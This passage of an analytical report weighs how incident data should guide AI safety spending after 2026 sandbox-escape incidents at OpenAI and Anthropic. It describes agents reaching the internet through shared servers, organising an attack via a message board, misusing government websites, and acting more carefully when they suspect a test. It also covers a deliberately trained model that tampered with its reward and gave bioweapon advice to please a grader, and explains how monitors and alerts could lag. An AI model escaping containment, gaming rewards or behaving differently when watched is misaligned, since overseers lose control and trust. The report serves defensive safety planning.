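Training may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers struggle to account for it, although Mythos 5.2 used outside resources less as its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) went on. The four newest models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. If they are careful because they suspect a test, they may be less careful in real work.

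### The case for slower development

Some of the best evidence that speed can cause faults comes from Anthropic. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could win by cheating.

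A developer can slow down like this on its own, but it may lose ground to competitors. Anthropic therefore distinguishes pacing within one company from pacing across the industry, and supports a lawful, verifiable mechanism for industry-wide pacing.

The choice depends partly on whether investigators can keep up with new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and says that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. By the end of an eight-week inquiry that began in July, the company could already have been using one or two newer models internally.

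Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) will make this evidence hard for outsiders to check. However, measured crossings fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 even as the model became more capable. If that pattern held outside tests, it would weaken the case for slowing development because of containment failures, though people may want slower development for other reasons.

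### A choice between two repairs

An invented example shows when better data would change a decision. A developer can make only one of two repairs. Repair A, which adds automatic sandbox checks, prevents 80% of failures caused by misconfiguration and 20% of other failures. Repair B, which changes training, prevents 10% of failures caused by misconfiguration and 60% of other failures.

Let p be the share of failures caused by misconfiguration. Then:

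- A prevents 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of all failures;
- B prevents 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p).

The two are equal when 1.1p = 0.4, so A prevents more failures when p exceeds about 36%.

Now suppose that each of the other failures does five times as much harm as a misconfiguration. Multiplying the (1 − p) terms by five gives 0.8p + 1(1 − p) for A and 0.1p + 3(1 − p) for B. These are equal when 2.7p = 2, so A prevents more harm only when p exceeds about 74%.

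The table applies these formulas to 100 failures, counting the harm from one misconfiguration as one unit.

| Share caused by misconfiguration | Failures prevented by A | Failures prevented by B | Harm prevented by A | Harm prevented by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 50 | 96 | 242 |
| 40% | 44 | 40 | 92 | 184 |
| 60% | 56 | 30 | 88 | 126 |
| 80% | 68 | 20 | 84 | 68 |

Data on cause are worth collecting when they could move the estimate of p across the threshold. Suppose all failures are equally harmful, and the developer thinks p is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. If it has to choose now, it should pick A, which prevents an average of 44 failures in every 100, compared with 40 for B. If it could learn p first, it would choose B in one case and A in the other, and prevent an average of 53. An investigation that settled the question could therefore prevent up to nine more failures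 in every 100, on average.

Sometimes more data on cause would not change the developer's priorities. Suppose the developer already knows that p is between 40% and 70%. Throughout that range, A prevents more failures, but B prevents more harm if each of the other failures does five times as much harm. The developer should then spend its money on finding out how severe the failures are.

The public record contains too little information to support either decision. Manifold Security's ledger had a full public explanation for only about 14 of its 59 incidents. If half of those 14 were misconfigurations, the share among all 59 could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, a range that includes both thresholds. With a random sample of 100 failures, half of them misconfigurations, the range would narrow to roughly 40% to 60%. The assumed effects of the repairs also need testing, and tests like Siren can provide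 some of the evidence.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced a four-part plan in August. Most of it corresponds to something that went wrong before or during the Hugging Face attack.

| Part | Main changes | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a controlled service; two separate layers of network isolation | Agents without direct internet access reached it through a shared server |
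| Monitoring | Monitoring of chains of thought extended to training and evaluations, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes | Earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal coding |
| Alignment | Wider use of training rewards for aligned behaviour; thresholds for intervening during training; tests of models that are only for internal use | Training had rewarded out-of-bounds probing, and a model never meant for release led the attack |
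| Incident response | Severity levels, named teams and clear authority to pause work | Staff let a run continue after an alert in June, and leaders did not know about the message board |

OpenAI took some precautions before it understood the causes. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access for its research sandboxes. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model and its derivatives. Some later measures are also precautions, such as having its own models continually search its infrastructure for weaknesses. OpenAI was developing many of its alignment methods before the attack, so the incident mainly led it to apply them more widely.

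OpenAI claims that its new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and OpenAI let the run continue after an alert on 27 June. The case for ranking monitoring highly therefore depends on whether people respond to alerts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar point about stored records, saying that logs are of little use if no one queries them.

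According to OpenAI's report, staff are expected to pause the activity themselves if they can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and the company was still working on a way to stop evaluations when nobody responds. Press accounts such as Fortune (2026) made the pause sound automatic. The alert can take up to 30 minutes and assessing it another 30, so an agent could continue for an hour. Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for less than an hour and still ran on 15 systems, so preventing harm that fast requires controls that block the action before it happens.

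None of the four parts focuses on test design, even though unsolved tasks dominated the agents' message board. Anthropic, by contrast, now requires its partners to confirm that a task can be solved before running it.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's best-known change, reassigning engineers to security work, began in April, before anyone had disclosed an incident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the reassignments alongside the pauses that followed the incidents. Anthropic made the change because it was worried about attackers stealing its models and about the growing number of agents it used internally. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

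The April effort was a precaution that blocked outbound traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default. Anthropic admits that the work overlooked evaluations, where the failures happened, and especially those run by third parties. With a good configuration record for those evaluations, Anthropic might have redirected some of the 150 engineers to them.

Several changes Anthropic made after July followed directly from findings. Models had reached the internet through connections that were supposed to be closed, so Anthropic turned off internet access by default for hacking tests and required a check before each one. Vague prompts and impossible tasks had contributed to the incidents, so it required explicit limits and solvable tasks. It also built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that its blocking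 monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but it had built them with those incidents in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch unfamiliar failures.

Other changes were precautions. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It strengthened the software anyway, largely because of what had happened at OpenAI. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, although its disclosed incidents had all occurred in evaluations. It told Axios it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

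Anthropic further limited live internet access in October, after finding that Claude had misused government websites. Engadget reports that the company dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and rebuilt others so that their tasks don't reach live sites. The company also heavily restricted the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

A finding also changed how Anthropic trains its models. For Mythos 5, the company had dropped the training tasks that reward accepting failure. It concluded that this was a mistake and said it would not trade alignment for usability in this way with more powerful models.

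### Three objections to using incident data

All of this assumes that past incidents are a reasonable guide to future ones, but a more capable model may fail in different ways. Even among current models, a result on one test can be a poor guide to another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in Anthropic's September simulation, yet it used outside credentials or files in 21% of the scenarios that Help Net Security describes. The two tests measured somewhat different behaviour, but anyone who relied on the September result would have been too optimistic.

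The mix of causes will probably change too. Suppose a developer has 60 misconfigurations and 40 other failures a year, so p is 60% and repair A prevents more failures than repair B. If each new generation of models doubles the other failures and misconfigurations stay at 60, p falls to 43% after one generation and 27% after two, when B would prevent more.

The best reply is to assume that incident data goes out of date. Anthropic has added scenarios based on the 2026 incidents to its standard pre-release tests, so it can check whether an old cause still matters in a new model. If p is falling by 15 points a generation, a developer can plan for the value it will have when the repair is ready. Some findings should also stay accurate longer than others. For example, how often people leave a connection open by mistake depends mostly on the people and their software, even if a more capable agent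 can do more damage through it.

A harder objection is that the worst event may have no precedent. Suppose ordinary failures cause 100 units of harm a year, and a disaster that would cause a million units has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The disaster's expected harm is 1,000 units a year, ten times that of the ordinary failures, but in most decades the incident log would contain no such disaster.

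Near misses and minor failures can provide some warning. In May, OpenAI's agents left harmless-looking notes for one another, and two months later agents used a similar message board to organise an attack. Researchers can also create a dangerous model on purpose and study it in simulation. Anthropic made a cheating version of Opus 4.8 by training it on 80 flawed environments where models had cheated or could have. The model attacked outside infrastructure in simulations, tampered with its own reward, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons.

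Incident data and inferences from what models can do will each miss some dangers. A developer should therefore reserve part of its safety budget for dangers it infers from its models' capabilities, and use incident data to divide the rest. The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement, and incident counts help little in setting it.

Counting visible failures may draw effort away from hidden ones. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case went undetected even longer, until Anthropic found it in August.

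Undetected failures can also distort the apparent mix of causes. Suppose a developer finds 100 failures, half of them misconfigurations. If its search catches 80% of misconfigurations, because they leave clear network traces, but only 40% of other failures, the true totals are about 63 misconfigurations and 125 other failures. The misconfiguration share, p, is then 33% instead of 50%, and the developer would wrongly choose repair A.

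Ignoring the visible failures would not make the hidden ones easier to find. The developer can correct the totals by planting cases of each kind and measuring how many the search catches. If it catches almost none of one kind, no correction will be reliable, and the developer should improve the search before making either repair.
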